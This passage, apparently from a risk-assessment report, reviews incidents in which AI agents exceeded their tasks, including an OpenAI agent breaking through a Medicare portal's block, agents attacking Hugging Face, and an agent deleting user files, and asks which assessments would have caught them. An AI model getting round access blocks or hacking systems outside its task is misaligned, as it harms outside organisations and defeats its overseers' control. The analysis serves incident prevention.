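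AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters. None of the agents broke out of the sandbox. Someone reviewing access would have found the open connection, seen that it had been approved, and probably left it open. AISI says the access had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, but that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". To notice the danger, AISI needed to estimate what the newer models could and would do with an open connection.

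An up-to-date list of failures might also have helped. OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and the unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. Anyone who added the attack to AISI's list that week would have had reason to ask whether these agents needed access to the whole internet. Few organisations update a risk assessment within four days, though AISI is better placed to do so than most.

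AISI's general security monitoring eventually flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. But nothing was monitoring the test itself for agents that exceeded their task.

### The Medicare statistics portal

The agents in the other three incidents were working on cyber challenges, but the agent in the Medicare incident was looking up public spending on medicine. On 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the research was part of an internal OpenAI test. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent viewed internal file names and non-public statistics, but OpenAI found no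 evidence that it had opened patient records.

Documents released in the Australian parliament on 23 November show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency 29 days later, at an address for tips from the public. The agency confirmed the flaw, rated the impact as low and took the portal offline. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will also look at why the government's own systems missed the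 intrusion.

Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", so the agent's skill was probably unsurprising by then. An access review at OpenAI would not have helped much, because an agent doing research needs the web and anyone can visit the portal. A security review of the portal, an old system, might have found the flaw, but OpenAI had no authority to conduct one. OpenAI could, however, have estimated the agent's propensity to break in when a website refused it something during ordinary work.

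The closest warning came six weeks earlier, on 8 May, when an agent doing an ordinary spreadsheet task also met a block and tried to break through it. A team that had filed that case under "training problems" would have had no reason to think of it when setting up a test of web research. A failure catalogue is more useful if each entry also describes the circumstances, such as "blocked while looking for information".

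The incident also points to a gap in the insurer's inventory, which lists only the AI systems the insurer uses. Other people's agents can also visit its claims portal, and one might not stop when the portal blocks access to another customer's file. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

### New capabilities or loose permissions

The table gives a judgement of what each kind of assessment would have flagged if someone had done it competently with the information available at the time.

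| Incident | List of past failures | Test of capability or propensity | Access review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not before May. By July, yes, from OpenAI's own records | Possibly, if the test gave many agents a way to find one another | The shared login, but not the unknown flaws |
| Anthropic's tests | Unlikely, because nobody had read the runs | The skill, yes. The response to a real target, only with a test designed for it | Yes |
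| AISI's runs | Possibly, from 21 July | Yes, if AISI had repeated it for the new models | Unlikely, because the access was deliberate |
| Medicare portal | Possibly, from the case on 8 May | Only if the test included refusals during ordinary work | At the portal, perhaps. At OpenAI, no |

People who blame permissions and isolation can almost completely explain Anthropic's incidents and can explain much of the Hugging Face attack. Their explanation is weaker for the AISI incident, where the permission was deliberate, and weakest for the Medicare incident, where the agent needed its access to do its job.

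The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence that a catalogue of observed failures misses new capabilities. OpenAI calls it the first known case in which a group of AI agents attacked anyone without authorisation, so no catalogue written in the spring could have included one. But OpenAI doesn't mention any assessment that predicted the attack, so the case doesn't show that a capability assessment would have caught the danger. OpenAI thinks the agents' communication grew out of training with an official tool for working together. An assessor who knew about that training could have asked what isolated agents would do if they found one another, but that question is easier to think of after the attack.

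OpenAI's explanation is as convenient for OpenAI as Anthropic's is for Anthropic, because emphasizing how new the agents' abilities were makes OpenAI's weak controls easier to excuse.

Critics of capability testing can add that the search for unobserved capabilities led to three of these incidents, and that outsiders bore some of the damage. That harm is serious, and Anthropic now argues that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. But the incidents are mainly a reason to contain tests better, since developers who skipped the tests would have learned about these abilities after release.

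A company that uses AI should be careful about applying the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic to itself. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler told companies that these disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern" but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Incidents from ordinary use have been more mundane. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that an in-house agent posted technical advice on an internal forum without permission and an employee followed it. For nearly two hours, employees could access sensitive data they weren't authorized to see. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, describes developers who lost files and whole databases after OpenAI had warned of such risks. A catalogue of observed failures and tighter permissions would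 cover both cases.

The rates from the tests don't carry over either. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its models' propensity to compromise systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and instructions that customers get. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of the insurer's 240,000 yearly claims, or 2,400, are impossible to settle within the rules. If the agent would try to get around a block on 5% of those claims under test conditions and on 0.05% with the customer version, it would still try about once a year in use. The insurer therefore needs to know how many such claims it has before it can judge whether a hundredfold reduction is enough.

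### Judging an assessment after the event

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Its account presents the signs in order and leaves out everything irrelevant. The staff on call on 27 June saw an alert that agents were hacking during a hacking test, where hacking was expected. OpenAI's report doesn't say how many similar alerts came to nothing, and nobody can judge how bad the staff's decision was without that number.

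Looking only at incidents favours whoever predicted trouble. Suppose one of the insurer's analysts writes 40 scenarios and one comes true. Colleagues will remember that one, though the other 39 have so far been false alarms. Another analyst who had called all 40 unlikely would look foolish, despite being right about 39. One case isn't enough to judge either analyst, particularly if the scenario that came true cost more than all the precautions against the other 39 would have.

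The same bias makes the claim that an access review would have caught the problem seem stronger. People who make it now know which connection to check, but a reviewer in March would have had hundreds of permissions to go through and no reason to start with that one. The claim is strongest for Anthropic's tests, because checking that a sealed environment really is sealed is an obvious step even when no one expects trouble.

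A fairer comparison would use assessments written and dated before the outcome. Researchers could also give assessors the records of a test as they stood on a given day, such as 7 July at OpenAI, mixed with records of similar tests that ended without incident. The assessors would say which tests they would stop, and the researchers could count the incidents they caught and the harmless tests they interrupted. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI tested its safeguards in a related way by replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved, and its new controls caught far more of the misbehaviour. This is a good way to check controls against known failures, but it can't measure false alarms because every case involved real misbehaviour.

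Such a comparison would need better records than most companies keep. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. To support the comparison, a log would also have to include false alarms. The insurer can start its own log by recording every payment the weekend limit stops, including those a handler later approves as genuine.
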